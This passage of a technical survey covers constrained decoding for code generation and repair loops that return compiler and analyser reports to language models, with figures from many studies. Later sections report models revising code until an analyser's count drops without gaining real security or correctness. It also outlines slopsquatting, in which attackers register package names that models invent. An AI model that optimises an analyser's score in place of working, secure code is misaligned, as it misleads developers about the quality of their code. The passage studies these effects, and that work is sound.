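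The way a developer writes the grammar also affects how much work the parser does. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) proves that two grammars for the same language always give the same masks but can require very different amounts of computation. For the language of all strings made of the letters a and b, a grammar that defines a string as a letter followed by a shorter string keeps the work per token constant. If the grammar instead defines a string as a letter or as two strings joined together, a parser that tracks every possible reading does work that grows with the square of the length.

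Enforcing valid syntax alone helps little with program code. In tests by Mündler and colleagues, only 6% of compilation errors were syntax errors. Li and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 1B solved 5.6% of a set of Go tasks at the first attempt, with or without a Go grammar. The gains are larger for data formats with detailed rules. A Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters produced exactly the right JSON document 28.3% of the time without constraints, 29.3% with a general JSON grammar, and 56.6% with a grammar built from each task's schema, which lists the required fields and their types.

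### Adding the type system

The other 94% of compilation errors in Mündler and colleagues' tests were type errors. Grammars of the usual kind cannot prevent these, because whether an expression has the right type depends on declarations elsewhere in the program. Their main example is an unfinished TypeScript function:

```typescript
function isInt(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
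  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

| Continuation | Syntax check | Type check | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | Blocks | Blocks | A bracket is still open |
| `ber` | Allows | Blocks | The program has no variable `number` |
| `()` | Allows | Blocks | `num` is a number, not a function |
| `, 10)` | Allows | Blocks | `parseInt` needs a string |
| `.toString()` | Allows | Allows | The result is a string |

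Without constraints, CodeLlama 34B wrote `, 10)` and the program did not compile. With type constraints, it wrote `.toString()`.

The test behind these results is a prefix automaton, which reads the program character by character. Each state represents a partly built syntax tree, the variables declared so far, their types and the type required at the current position. The automaton can be in several states at once because a fragment often has several readings. For example, if the program also had a string variable `numText`, `num` could be a complete name or the start of a longer one. By design, every reachable state leads to at least one complete, well-typed program, so a fragment passes as long as at least one state remains.

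To keep this promise, the automaton must determine whether an unfinished expression can still get the required type. It does so in two steps:

1. Find the types that the expression could have if the model only finished the current name or value. Here that is `number`.
2. Search for a chain of operations that leads from one of these types to the required type, `string`.

The search treats types as points and operations as arrows between them. The `.toString` arrow leads from `number` to `() => string`, the type of a function that takes no arguments and returns a string. Calling that function leads to `string`, so the automaton allows `.toString`. The search marks each type it visits to avoid loops. Because some operations produce ever more complicated function types, it also skips most types that are more complex than its start or goal. Skipping them can block an unusual but valid program,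 but cannot let an ill-typed one through.

Mündler and colleagues tested six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on short tasks from the HumanEval and MBPP collections. When the models wrote programs from descriptions or translated them from Python, type constraints reduced the number that failed to compile by 75.3% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP. Preventing every syntax error would have reduced it by 9.0% and 4.9%. In one case, a model wrote a function that looped to find a number's largest divisor but returned nothing if it found none. The automaton prevented the function from ending there, and the model added `return 1`.

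The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, by a relative 3.5% for writing code from descriptions and 5.0% or 5.5% for translation (the paper gives both figures). On HumanEval, Qwen2.5 32B rose from 79.6% to 81.8%. The gain was larger for repairing programs that did not compile, where the number of correct repairs rose by 37% on average.

Generation took 39.1% longer on HumanEval and 52.1% longer on MBPP. The loop limited the slowdown because the first token it sampled was valid 99.4% of the time. When the researchers computed complete masks by running their type test on the whole vocabulary, every task exceeded the five-minute limit.

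Most of the remaining compilation errors came from programs that the model never finished writing. In one, the automaton blocked CodeLlama from calling `.sort` on a number. The model wrote `.toString` instead, then kept adding `.slice`, `.split` and `.reverse` without finishing the expression.

### When the constraint makes code worse

In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) reran the method on the same six models and found that it usually lowered the share of programs that passed their tests. They ran every task ten times at each of three temperatures, which control how random the choice of tokens is. Unconstrained generation did significantly better in 22 of 24 settings, with no significant difference in the other two. The table gives results for the weakest and strongest models at the lowest temperature, and its last two columns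 show results after the extra training described below.

| Model and tasks | Passed, unconstrained | Passed, constrained | Constrained runs that hit a limit | Unconstrained, after training | Constrained, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, HumanEval | 35.7% | 32.0% | 6.4% | 32.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | 50.4% | 44.9% | 9.5% | 48.5% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, HumanEval | 82.3% | 72.3% | 3.5% | 82.0% | 77.6% |
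| Qwen2.5 32B, MBPP | 79.5% | 70.1% | 4.8% | 80.1% | 76.3% |

Runs were limited to 300 seconds and 1,000 tokens, and at most 0.1% of unconstrained runs reached either limit. For Qwen on HumanEval, runs that reached a limit account for about a third of the ten-point loss. The constrainer, which tests the tokens, also crashed on some programs. Other programs compiled but did the wrong thing.

Biagiola and colleagues attribute the losses to the constrainer rejecting valid programs. The constrainer covers only part of TypeScript and does not support user-defined classes or forward references, in which code uses a function before its definition. In one task, counting even and odd palindromes up to a given number, the unconstrained model called `isPalindrome(i)` in the main function and defined `isPalindrome` below it, which TypeScript allows. The constrainer accepted only names that already existed,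 so once the model had written `is`, it had to continue with something like the built-in `isNaN`, which tests whether a value is not a number. The resulting program compiled but counted the wrong things. In other runs, the model repeated the same text until it reached a limit.

The constrainer's own type checker rejected 982 (23%) of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without constraints. At the lowest temperature, models assigned significantly lower probability to constrained programs than to unconstrained ones on 16% to 33% of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark. Programs that hit a limit were the least probable. The difference disappeared on tasks that the model solved both with and without constraints.

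The two studies are compatible because they constrained different programs. Mündler and colleagues kept every unconstrained program that compiled and regenerated only the failures under constraints, to estimate the effect of a constrainer that covers all of TypeScript. A program that does not compile passes no tests, so regenerating the failures could not lower the pass rate. Biagiola and colleagues constrained every program, including those that would have been correct anyway. Their results are the better guide to what happens if a developer turns on the existing constrainer. The earlier results support a more limited use, in which the model first generates code without constraints and the constrainer is applied only after a compilation error. The experiment did not compare this with an unconstrained second attempt, so some of the gain may come from trying again rather than from the constraints.

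One remedy is to train the model to write programs that the constrainer accepts. Biagiola and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for programs that the constrainer's type checker accepted and 0 for others. Fewer runs hit a limit, and Qwen's constrained results rose by five to six percentage points but stayed below its unconstrained ones. For Gemma on HumanEval, the gap closed mainly because the unconstrained results got worse. This was probably because the reward did not depend on whether a program did its job. The training tasks came from the same benchmarks as the tests, so the gains on new tasks may be smaller.

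The other remedy is a constrainer that accepts every valid program. This is impractical for a language as complicated as TypeScript, so the experiment used TOML, a simple format for configuration files. Constraining generation with a complete TOML grammar raised the share of documents that exactly matched the reference answer from 31.3% to 48.1% for Gemma 2 2B and from 40.3% to 41.3% for Qwen2.5 32B. The share stayed at 62.5% for the newer Qwen3-Coder-Next, which has 80 billion parameters and made almost no syntax errors without the constraint.

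They then removed single features from the grammar. Forbidding comments did no harm. Forbidding the space before an equals sign, so that the model had to write `foo= 1`, cut Qwen3-Coder-Next's exact matches from 62.5% to 1.9%, and nearly all its runs hit a limit. The space has no meaning in TOML, but the model had learned to write it almost every time. The harm from an incomplete constrainer therefore depends on how often the model uses the missing feature.

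### Masking and conditioning

Even a perfect mask changes how often the model writes each valid program, compared with sampling from the unmasked model and discarding invalid outputs (conditioning on validity). Alpay and Senturk give a small example in which only two outputs are valid, `a` and `ba`. The unmasked model starts with `a` with probability 0.6 and with `b` with probability 0.4. After `a`, it stops with probability 0.1 and otherwise continues with something invalid. After `b`, it writes the required `a` with probability 0.01 and then stops.

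| Output | Original model | Masked | Conditioned on validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a` | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.06 / 0.064 = 0.9375 |
| `ba` | 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004 | 0.4 | 0.004 / 0.064 = 0.0625 |

Both first tokens can lead to a valid output, so the mask leaves their probabilities alone. After `b`, it forces the model to write an `a` that the model considered very unlikely. As a result, `ba` appears more than six times as often as it should. To get the right probabilities, the software would have to weight each token by the model's chance of finishing validly after it:

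P(t | s, valid) = P(t | s) · h(s followed by t) / h(s)

h(s) is the probability that the unconstrained model, continuing from s, ends with a valid output. In the example, h is 0.1 after `a` and 0.01 after `b`. A mask treats every nonzero h as 1.

In the palindrome program, the model wrote `is` because it was about to write `isPalindrome`, which the constrainer would reject. Correct weighting would have made `is` less likely and favoured openings the model could finish well, such as defining the helper function first.

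Computing h exactly would require summing over all possible continuations, which is not feasible. The simplest alternative is to generate without constraints and discard invalid outputs. This gives exactly the right probabilities, but in the example only 6.4% of outputs are valid, so each valid output takes about 16 attempts on average. ASAp (Park et al., 2024) masks tokens but also records the dead ends it reaches and makes later samples less likely to approach them. Its probabilities converge to the correct ones as the number of samples grows.

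In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) present SHIM, a correction that learns to estimate h and needs less computation. For each grammar, they let the model write 1,000 outputs without constraints and recorded which ones parsed. They then trained a small statistical model to predict success from the candidate token and the parser's current state. During generation, SHIM multiplies each token's masked probability by this prediction. Since it only reweights tokens that the mask allows, every finished output is still valid.

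On 14 small grammars for logical formulas, the simpler version of SHIM brought the probabilities about four times closer to the correct ones than masking did, by a standard measure of the distance between distributions. It did worse than masking on two of the grammars. Training took at most five minutes. Each output then took 2.5 seconds on average, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. On a full SQL grammar, ASAp needed about 84 minutes for one output. The ASAp timings come from the developers of a competing method, who stopped ASAp after 100 samples per grammar because it was so slow. They also measured only how closely the outputs followed the model's probabilities, not how many were correct, and a model that assigns high probability to bad code will still do so after a perfect correction.

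### Grammars that change during generation

A fixed grammar usually allows any identifier wherever a name can appear, including names that do not exist. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*, found many errors involving nonexistent names in little-known languages. In TileLang, a language for programming graphics processors, a small model passed the invented name `ictensor_q_newQ` to a function that multiplies matrices. Stronger models make related mistakes. In every sample, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote `T.Buffer`, which comes from a neighbouring language, instead of TileLang's `T.Tensor`.

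The tool GPROJ rewrites the grammar as the model writes the program. When the model declares a buffer, GPROJ adds the buffer's name and type to a list. When the model reaches a place that requires a buffer, GPROJ replaces the rule "any identifier" with a choice between the buffers on the list. In one case, the ordinary grammar allowed 32,451 tokens at the start of a buffer name, while the rewritten rule allowed only those that begin a declared name. For SQL, the list holds the database's tables and columns.

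No program generated with GPROJ referred to a nonexistent name. In the SQL tests, the share of queries that returned the right result rose from 76% to 100%. Generation was 17.3% slower on average than without constraints. GPROJ restricts much less than a full type system does, so it leaves the model free to choose the algorithm, but it can also accept a declared name that is wrong for the task.

Adding a grammar rule during generation can make the parser's record of open constructs out of date, because the new rule may allow new readings of the text so far. Parsing all the text again would correct the record. Hua, Su and colleagues (2026), in *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks*, avoid this with a tool called GramDelta, which records the positions where the parser expected each kind of construct. If the new rule describes an expression, GramDelta goes back only to the positions where an expression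 was expected and works out what follows from there. The result is identical to parsing everything again, and a typical update is about 11 times faster. GramDelta can only add rules, so it cannot remove a variable's name when the variable goes out of scope.

### Constraints on what the program means

The methods so far check a program's form, its types and its names. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets developers add other rules. In one example, the model is asked for a sum of odd numbers whose total is even. If it has written `1+2`, ChopChop blocks a plus sign next, because that would make the even number 2 a term in the sum. It allows another 2, because the number could still become 221, and 1 + 221 is an even sum of odd numbers.

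ChopChop represents the possible completions of the text so far as a set of syntax trees. The set is usually infinite, but the tool can store a finite description of it because the description can refer to itself, as in "a sum is a number, or a sum plus a number". The developer writes functions that remove trees from the set, such as one that keeps only odd numbers. If the set is empty after these functions run, the tool blocks the proposed token. Because the functions work on trees, the developer does not have to deal with spaces, brackets or half-written words.

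In the first of two experiments, three models with 6.7 to 13 billion parameters had to rewrite short formulas without changing their meaning. Rice's theorem rules out a general test for equivalence, so ChopChop accepted only formulas that it could derive from the original through listed rules, such as x + y = y + x. It built a compact table of all the formulas that these rules produce, up to a fixed amount of work, and blocked tokens that could not lead to a formula in the table. The models succeeded in 124 of 150 attempts, compared with 39 when only the grammar constrained them and 26 without constraints. The grammar alone did not stop one model from starting to write "Here is an equivalent refactored version of the program", which is valid in that small language as a series of function calls.

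The second experiment constrained types in a small part of TypeScript. The table shows how many of 1,080 attempts produced a program that compiled.

| Method | Programs that compiled |
|---|---|
| Grammar only | 651 |
| No constraints | 781 |
| ChopChop with types | 932 |
| Mündler and colleagues' tool | 1,035 |

The grammar did worse than no constraints, probably because it excluded most of TypeScript and so blocked programs that would have compiled. Biagiola and colleagues describe this effect. Mündler and colleagues' tool did best because it covers more of the language. Nagy and colleagues did not run the programs, so these numbers do not measure how many were correct.

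They also describe a failure that no check of the current text can prevent. A model declared `divisors` as a constant, then wrote a loop that needed to reduce it. The declaration was legal, and many valid programs could have followed it, but not the one the model was writing. When the constraint blocked the assignment, the model could not go back and change the declaration. In such cases, models tend to fill the rest of the program with useless but legal text.

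Maghera, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *AGDECODE*, apply constraints to undefined behaviour in C, meaning operations for which the language standard prescribes no result. A program that performs one may crash, or it may continue with wrong data. A fragment based on their example contains two:

```c
void store(int n) {
    int *x = malloc(sizeof(int));
    *x = 16 / n;
```

`malloc` returns a null pointer if no memory is available, and writing through a null pointer is undefined behavior. The division is also undefined if `n` is 0. The model has to generate a check such as `if (x == NULL || n == 0) return;` before the pointer write and the division, because no code added after them can make them safe.

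AGDecode builds a syntax tree of the unfinished program, with gaps for the unwritten parts. It turns the tree and the safety rules into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, an SMT solver. One safety rule, for example, requires the divisor to be nonzero on every path that reaches a division. The solver looks for a way to fill the gaps so that every rule holds. If there is none, AGDecode blocks the proposed token. Maghera and colleagues proved that the method makes no mistakes if the solver always gives an answer, and checked the core of the proof in Rocq.

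In tests of CodeLlama 13B on 77 C tasks, the solver failed to finish between 21.7% and 25.4% of checks within the five-second limit. Treating a timeout as a failure is safe but blocks valid code. The experiments treated timeouts as passes and relied on later checks, so the finished program has a guarantee only if a later check succeeds for the whole text. Checks that confirmed a fragment typically took one to two seconds, far longer than applying a grammar mask.

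The evidence that AGDecode improves the code consists of examples. One program began with `assert(arr)`, which stops the program if the pointer `arr` is null. When the researchers deleted that line, the tool blocked the bracket in `arr[`. A model can often recover at that point by writing a comparison such as `arr == NULL`. It usually cannot recover after writing the dereference operator `*`, because C then requires a pointer and possibly none of the available pointers is safe. The rules cover null pointers, division by zero and uninitialized variables. They do not model the contents of memory, so AGDecode would not block code that reads past the end of an array.

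## Returning compiler and analyser reports to the model

A repair loop lets the model finish a program, runs an ordinary compiler or analyser on it and puts the report into the next prompt. Unlike constrained decoding, it doesn't need the model's token probabilities or a test that works on unfinished code, so developers can build one around any model, including those behind commercial services, and any tool that prints its findings.

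### The repair loop

```
code = model(task)
repeat at most 5 times:
    report = check(code)
    if report is empty: stop
    code = model(task + code + report)
return code
```

Suppose the model writes `average(delays)` in `report.py`, leaving out the required argument `if_empty`. Pyright, a type checker for Python, reports the missing argument. With this message in the prompt, the model writes `average(delays, if_empty=0)`. Pyright's next report lists no problems, so the loop stops, although nothing has checked whether 0 is the right value.

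*Ensuring trustworthy code* (Shaikhelislamov, Drobyshevskiy and Belevancev, 2024) describes CodePatchLLM, an early system that returns compiler errors and alerts from the analyser Svace to the model. With this feedback, more of CodeLlama's solutions to programming puzzles compiled and worked. Other systems return failed tests or a program verifier's errors, so somebody must first write the tests or the specification.

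Many loops also run tests after each round and discard a revision that fails them. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 124 studies of loops with tool feedback and found that loops driven by analysers kept programs working mainly when they included this test step. Only 12 of the studies measured any quality other than correctness and the one they were trying to improve.

The content of the report matters too. In one system in the review that aimed to make programs faster, CodeLlama 70B's programs became 51.9% slower when the report gave only total time and memory, but 9.6% faster when it broke these down by line. Explaining the report in plain English helps less reliably. In an experiment by Yan and colleagues that Livshits describes, GPT-4o's explanations of CodeQL alerts helped models that follow instructions well. Kadam adds that the explanations were not consistently better than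 the raw alerts on real-world tasks.

### How far to trust each kind of report

Compiler errors are the most reliable reports, because a program that the compiler rejects cannot run until something is fixed. The message may point to the wrong line, and sometimes the problem is on the build machine, such as a missing library.

Type errors are just as reliable in languages such as Java and Rust, where the compiler checks the types. In Python, a separate tool has to infer many of the types, and a program can run correctly even when the tool reports an error. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) compared such tools' reports with the results of running the code. On DS-1000, a collection of data science tasks, half of the GPT-4 programs flagged by the type checker Pyright contained an error, compared with 16%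 of those flagged by Mypy, another type checker.

Style warnings are usually accurate because they report facts that are easy to check, such as whether a function exceeds the permitted length. But they concern how easy the code is to read and change, so a program can trigger all of them and still be correct.

Security alerts are the least reliable reports, because a rule matches a code pattern without establishing whether an attacker could exploit it in that program. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, reviewed 1,080 generated code samples by hand and compared their findings with those of CodeQL and the pattern-matching analyser Semgrep. Both tools raised many false alarms and missed much of the insecure code in several categories of weakness.

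False alarms can do damage if a model acts on them. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) ran 406 fixes that language-model reviewers had proposed for correct programs, and 17.5% failed the tests or did not run. When reviewers rejected a program that did have a bug, 93.1% of their proposed fixes passed. A repair loop needs correct bug reports to be much more common than false alarms.

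### Judging repairs by the analyser's own count

A model can often revise code until an analyser reports no issues. In one experiment, a model wrote code for 50 prompts and revised it up to five times using reports from SonarQube, a widely used analyser for bugs, security and style. In 94% of runs it cleared every issue, after 1.34 rounds on average. But the experiment used SonarQube both to guide the repairs and to evaluate them, so the result shows only that the model could remove what SonarQube reports. It doesn't show whether the programs still worked, or whether the weaknesses were gone or had only changed into a form that no rule matches.

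Kadam's own experiment used independent measures and also controlled for cost. The loop returned up to three findings per round from the Python tools Pylint, Bandit and Safety. It kept a revision only if it had fewer findings and passed the example tests in the prompt. The alternative, best-of-four, spent the same number of model calls on four separate programs, discarded those that failed the example tests, and used the same tools to choose the best of the rest. These are the results for Claude Opus 5.5, one of four models in the main experiment:

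| Measure | One attempt | Best of four | Analyser loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | 21.37 | 15.32 | 7.81 |
| Security issues per 1,000 lines | 3.40 | 2.78 | 1.20 |
| Readability and maintainability, scored from 1 to 5 by a model | 4.30 | 4.73 | 4.53 |
| Working and secure, CWEval | 74.85% | 78.17% | 79.89% |
| Working and secure, BaxBench | 58.54% | 60.50% | 61.53% |
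| Correct, HumanEval+ | 96.40% | 98.11% | 90.23% |
| Correct, recent programming contests | 69.82% | 68.03% | 72.17% |

The loop is far ahead in the first two rows. These come from SonarQube, whose counts include the findings of the tools in the loop. CWEval checks security with tests. BaxBench has the model write the back end of a web application, then starts the server and attacks it with working exploits. On both benchmarks, the loop's lead over best-of-four is within the margin of error. The model that scored readability rated best-of-four's code more readable than the loop's for all four models.

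It is uncertain whether the loop also makes programs less correct. The drop on HumanEval+ is large, but that benchmark is old and has probably leaked into training data. On contest problems published after the models' training, no technique differed significantly from a single attempt. On DeepSWE, which consists of long tasks in real projects, Opus 5.5 succeeded 66.24% of the time with the loop and 75.17% in one attempt, a significant drop. The other three models in the main experiment had no significant drop on DeepSWE.

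Other kinds of feedback can overstate progress even more. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four kinds of feedback over five rounds on CWEval. They compared the rise in the share of programs each feedback method accepted as secure with the rise in the share that passed hidden functional and security tests.

| Source of feedback | Rise by its own verdict | Rise in hidden tests |
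|---|---|---|
| CodeQL alerts | 5.0 points | 6.7 points |
| A model that read the source code | 16.0 points | 0 points |
| A model that wrote security tests | 11.8 points | −1.7 points |
| FALCON | 33.3 points | 25.2 points |

CodeQL's reports were not exaggerated here, but they helped only a little. FALCON, the developers' own system, runs attack scripts against the program and gives the model a record of any attack that worked. The model then has evidence of a real weakness rather than a pattern that might be harmless.

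### Giving the model alerts while it writes

A complete repair loop has the model rewrite the program many times. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) tested a less compute-intensive method that interrupts the model as soon as an alert appears. They designed two versions, both of which run Semgrep after each new line if the code so far is syntactically valid.

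In the version called Comment, the model introduces each block of code with a comment such as `# We will now read the XML file`. If Semgrep flags a line, the software deletes everything after the last such comment before that line. It then adds a second comment that begins "I will avoid this issue" and includes Semgrep's message, and the model continues from there.

Steering deletes the flagged line and everything after it, then adds the alert to the end of the user's message with a recommended fix. The prompt instructs the model to put the task first if the fix would conflict with it. If the same alert returns, the software deletes the whole program, because the cause may be an early decision such as which library to import. It allows at most five of these rollbacks.

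They compared both versions with three existing methods:

- FDSP runs Bandit on the finished program. The model describes the report in words, proposes several fixes, and refines the program with each of them until Bandit reports nothing.
- PromSec does not give the model the report. A neural network alters a graph of the program, the model rewrites the code to match, and the number of weakness types that Bandit finds serves as the score to reduce.
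- Self-Refine uses no analyser. The model criticises its own program and revises it until it has no more criticisms.

The tests covered DeepSeek-V4.1-flash and two older models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Qwen2.5-72B, on three Python benchmarks with independent oracles. RiskyPy has 73 tasks, chosen because analysers had flagged a model's solutions to them. Its oracle is a language model, whose verdicts matched those of two engineers on 84.9% of the programs on which the engineers agreed. The engineers disagreed on 17 of 50 programs, a sign that the judgement is hard. SecEvalPlus has 140 tasks with security tests, and its weaknesses seldom match an analyser's patterns. The third benchmark is a set of 84 Python tasks from BaxBench.

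For DeepSeek, the table shows the share of programs that were both functional and secure, and the number of output tokens relative to generation without guidance.

| Method | RiskyPy | SecEvalPlus | BaxBench | Tokens on RiskyPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 52.5% | 31.4% | 38.9% | 1.0× |
| Self-Refine | 63.5% | 31.2% | 37.7% | 18.3× |
| FDSP | 66.2% | 31.2% | 2.4% | 9.8× |
| PromSec | 44.7% | 29.3% | 38.1% | 24.1× |
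| Comment | 45.7% | 34.3% | 38.9% | 1.9× |
| Steering | 64.4% | 34.8% | 28.6% | 1.7× |

On RiskyPy, Steering did almost as well as FDSP with less than a fifth of the tokens. But it took longer, because it ran Semgrep after every line and restarted the model. Generation took 9.6 times as long as without guidance, compared with 8.0 times for FDSP. Steering raised the share of programs judged secure from 54.3% to 77.6%, but lowered the share that worked from 96.3% to 82.2%. Self-Refine did nearly as well without an analyser, so much of the gain may come from prompting the model to review security again.

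These were the best results. No method significantly improved either Qwen model on any benchmark, and none of the gains on SecEvalPlus was significant.

### Why alerts often fail to help

Alerts can only help with weaknesses that the analyser detects. On SecEvalPlus, between 62.0% and 87.3% of the functional programs were insecure, depending on the model, and Semgrep and Bandit together flagged at most 5.6% of those insecure programs. On RiskyPy, they flagged at least 80% of the insecure programs, but between 39% and 52% of the functional programs they flagged were secure. On BaxBench, DeepSeek's working applications were no more likely to be exploitable if they had been flagged. Exploits succeeded against 38.6% of the flagged working applications and 41.0% of all working applications.

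Models also follow alerts that contradict the task, which Lunghi and colleagues call overcompliance. BaxBench runs each server in a container and requires it to listen on the address 0.0.0.0 so that the tests can reach it from outside. A Semgrep rule flags this address because it might expose a private service on another machine. Steering passed this alert to the models in 83 cases where the unguided program had worked. The models removed the required address in 79 of them, although they were told to put the task first. With FDSP, 2.4% of DeepSeek's applications worked, compared with 65.9% without guidance.

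Steering reduced the share of DeepSeek's applications that the exploits broke into from 32.1% to 22.2%, but an exploit also fails if it cannot reach the server, so the resulting servers can look safer than they are. Developers usually ignore false alarms, which at least leaves the code working, and models can do the same. When a rule flagged requests to web addresses computed at run time, which many of the tasks needed, DeepSeek kept the requests in 53.4% of cases. Because it did this unreliably, Lunghi and colleagues recommend removing alerts that conflict with the task before the model receives them. They also suggest requiring the model to answer an alert by either fixing the problem or justifying the code from the specification.

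The weaker models had trouble with fixes that affect more than one line. A model can often make XML parsing safer by replacing the standard parser with one from the `defusedxml` library. Removing `eval`, which runs text as Python code, is harder because a calculator built on it, for example, needs a new way to evaluate the user's formulas. In cases with an `eval` alert, DeepSeek ended with a functional and secure program 63.6% of the time and never broke a working one. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 3.2% of cases and broke a working program in 36.5%. The much smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-14B did about as badly, so size alone does not explain the difference.

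The analyser's own counts would not have revealed most of these problems. On RiskyPy, Lunghi and colleagues compared four methods (Comment, Steering, and FDSP with either Bandit or Semgrep) against no guidance on each of the three models. Guidance significantly increased the share of working programs without alerts in all 12 comparisons. By the independent oracle's measure, working and secure programs increased significantly in only 2 of them, FDSP and Steering on DeepSeek.

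### Invented functions and packages

Models sometimes call functions that a library does not have, or import libraries that do not exist. Miranda-Pena and colleagues found these errors in 8.1% to 40% of answers to Python tasks that required libraries. The six models they tested were small or are now old.

Static tools are good at catching a missing library or a misspelt function because they only have to look up the name. They are less reliable when the available functions depend on what happened earlier in the program. In a popular data library, for example, selecting one column of a table gives a different type of object from selecting two. Type checkers can also miss errors when a library's description of its functions is too loose. They accepted a list of pairs for NumPy's `random.choice`, which needs a one-dimensional list.

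Depending on the model and benchmark, the tools caught between 14% and 85% of the inventions. To estimate the upper limit for static analysis, Miranda-Pena and colleagues examined 600 failures by hand. They judged that it could catch at most 77.0% on DS-1000, 70.5% on Odex and 48.5% on BigCodeBench. The rest depended on the contents of the input data or on details missing from the request, or came from faulty benchmark tests.

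A model could not always repair an invention, even after it was caught. The model o3-mini received GPT-4's failed programs, with or without a report from the type checker Pyright. On DS-1000, repairs with the report raised the share of GPT-4's programs that ran from 76.8% to 82.1%, but the share with the right answer rose only from 47.7% to 48.7%. Repairs without the report raised both shares slightly more, to 85.3% and 49.3%. On Odex, the share with the right answer rose from 35.2% to 43.2% with or without the report.

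Invented packages are also a security risk. In an attack known as slopsquatting, an attacker registers an invented name, uploads malicious code under it, and waits for developers to install it on a model's advice. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) measured how often five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 invent packages, by checking the names in 199,840 answers against PyPI and npm, the Python and JavaScript registries. The share of mentioned packages that did not exist ranged from 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini). DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model tested, was at 4.80%. The best commercial models of 2024 had similar rates, while open models then averaged 21.7%.

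All five models invented the same 104 names, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. Such packages seem rare so far. Within six months, people had registered about 1% of the invented names, and one of those packages contained malware. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries had since removed.

A tool can prevent many of these installations by looking up each package before installing it, but a package can exist and still be the wrong one. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) examined 179 suspicious package names that coding models running on local computers had recommended. About half did not exist. The rest did, so a lookup would have let them through, but a classifier had flagged them because of details such as their PyPI descriptions. One was `skimage`. Programmers import an image library under that name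 but have to install it as `scikit-image`. The difference between import names and package names can also cause false alarms. Churilov had to remove 26 names from an earlier list of invented packages because they came from correct import statements.

### Fixing alerts in existing code

Old projects can have thousands of unresolved alerts. In these projects, the repair loop starts from finished code that usually has tests, which make it easier to notice when a fix breaks something.

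*CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that decides whether an alert is real, then either fixes the code or suppresses the alert. It accepts a change only if the project builds, the alert is gone, no new alerts appear and all tests pass. On 1,000 SonarQube alerts from 106 Java projects, the agent produced plausible fixes for 96.8%. The end-to-end rate of correct results was 86.3%, so passing all four checks did not guarantee correctness. Each alert cost a few cents and took a couple of minutes.

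GitHub has offered automatic fixes for CodeQL alerts since 2024. When it opened the service to public testing that March, it reported that the suggestions fixed more than two-thirds of the vulnerabilities found, with little or no editing (GitHub, 2024). In August, GitHub's *Found means fixed* (2024) reported data from customers' projects between May and July. Developers fixed vulnerabilities three times as fast when they had a suggestion, and twelve times as fast for SQL injection. GitHub sells the service, and its speed figures measure how soon an alert closed, not whether the fix was correct. Alerts with a suggestion may also have been easier to fix.

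The early service suggested a change and left the rest to the developer. GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026) describes the current version, in which an agent reads the relevant files, writes a fix and reruns the analysis, repeating this if necessary. It then opens a draft for a developer to review, typically after two to four minutes. Rerunning CodeQL confirms that the alert has gone, but the experiments on generated code suggest that a reviewer should also check whether the program still does what it should.

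GitHub's announcements do not include the share of fixes that developers accept. Meta's *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) reports an acceptance rate for an agent that starts from failed tests instead of alerts. Over three months, engineers accepted 25.5% of the nearly 1,600 changes the agent proposed.

### Whether repeated revision makes code less secure

Each round of a loop can also break working code. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) asked GPT-4o to improve each of ten secure C and Java programs ten times in a row. After five rounds, the number of critical vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6%. When the prompts asked for faster code, the model removed the bounds checks from a memory function in the first round, and by the seventh it had written a memory manager with several serious bugs.

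This experiment is often a poor guide to repair loops, because the model received no reports from an analyser and most of the prompts asked for something other than security. The programs also started with no known vulnerabilities, so the count could not fall. The prompts that asked for new features led to 158 vulnerabilities in total, and those that asked for better security led to 38. Even the security prompts added some, for instance when the model replaced a standard encryption library with its own code.

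Repeatedly asking a model only for better security tends to improve its code, mostly in the first round. In *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025), five models reflected on their programs and revised them three times. The average share of secure programs rose from 70.74% to 79.43%, and 6.00 of those 8.69 percentage points came in the first round. By the last round, new vulnerabilities were appearing in about 1% to 2% of programs.

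Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, studied 5,968 runs of a loop that returns an analyser's reports to the model. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large wrote configurations for cloud servers, and the analyser Checkov tested these against a list of security rules. The average pass rate rose from 73% to 83.4% after the fourth revision, then fell to 82.6% after the fifth. Many studies miss such a decline because they report the score of the best version so far, which can never fall.

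In 13.8% of runs, at least one revision broke a rule that had been passing, if partial failures are counted. A partial failure occurs when, for example, two storage areas are encrypted and a revision leaves one of them unencrypted. The rate is 3.3% if only rules that went from passing everywhere to failing everywhere are counted. The stricter count excludes some real damage, as the storage example shows, so the true rate probably lies between the two. Most of the failures happened when the model reorganised the configuration instead of changing a single setting. Agyekum and Santos recommend stopping after three rounds.

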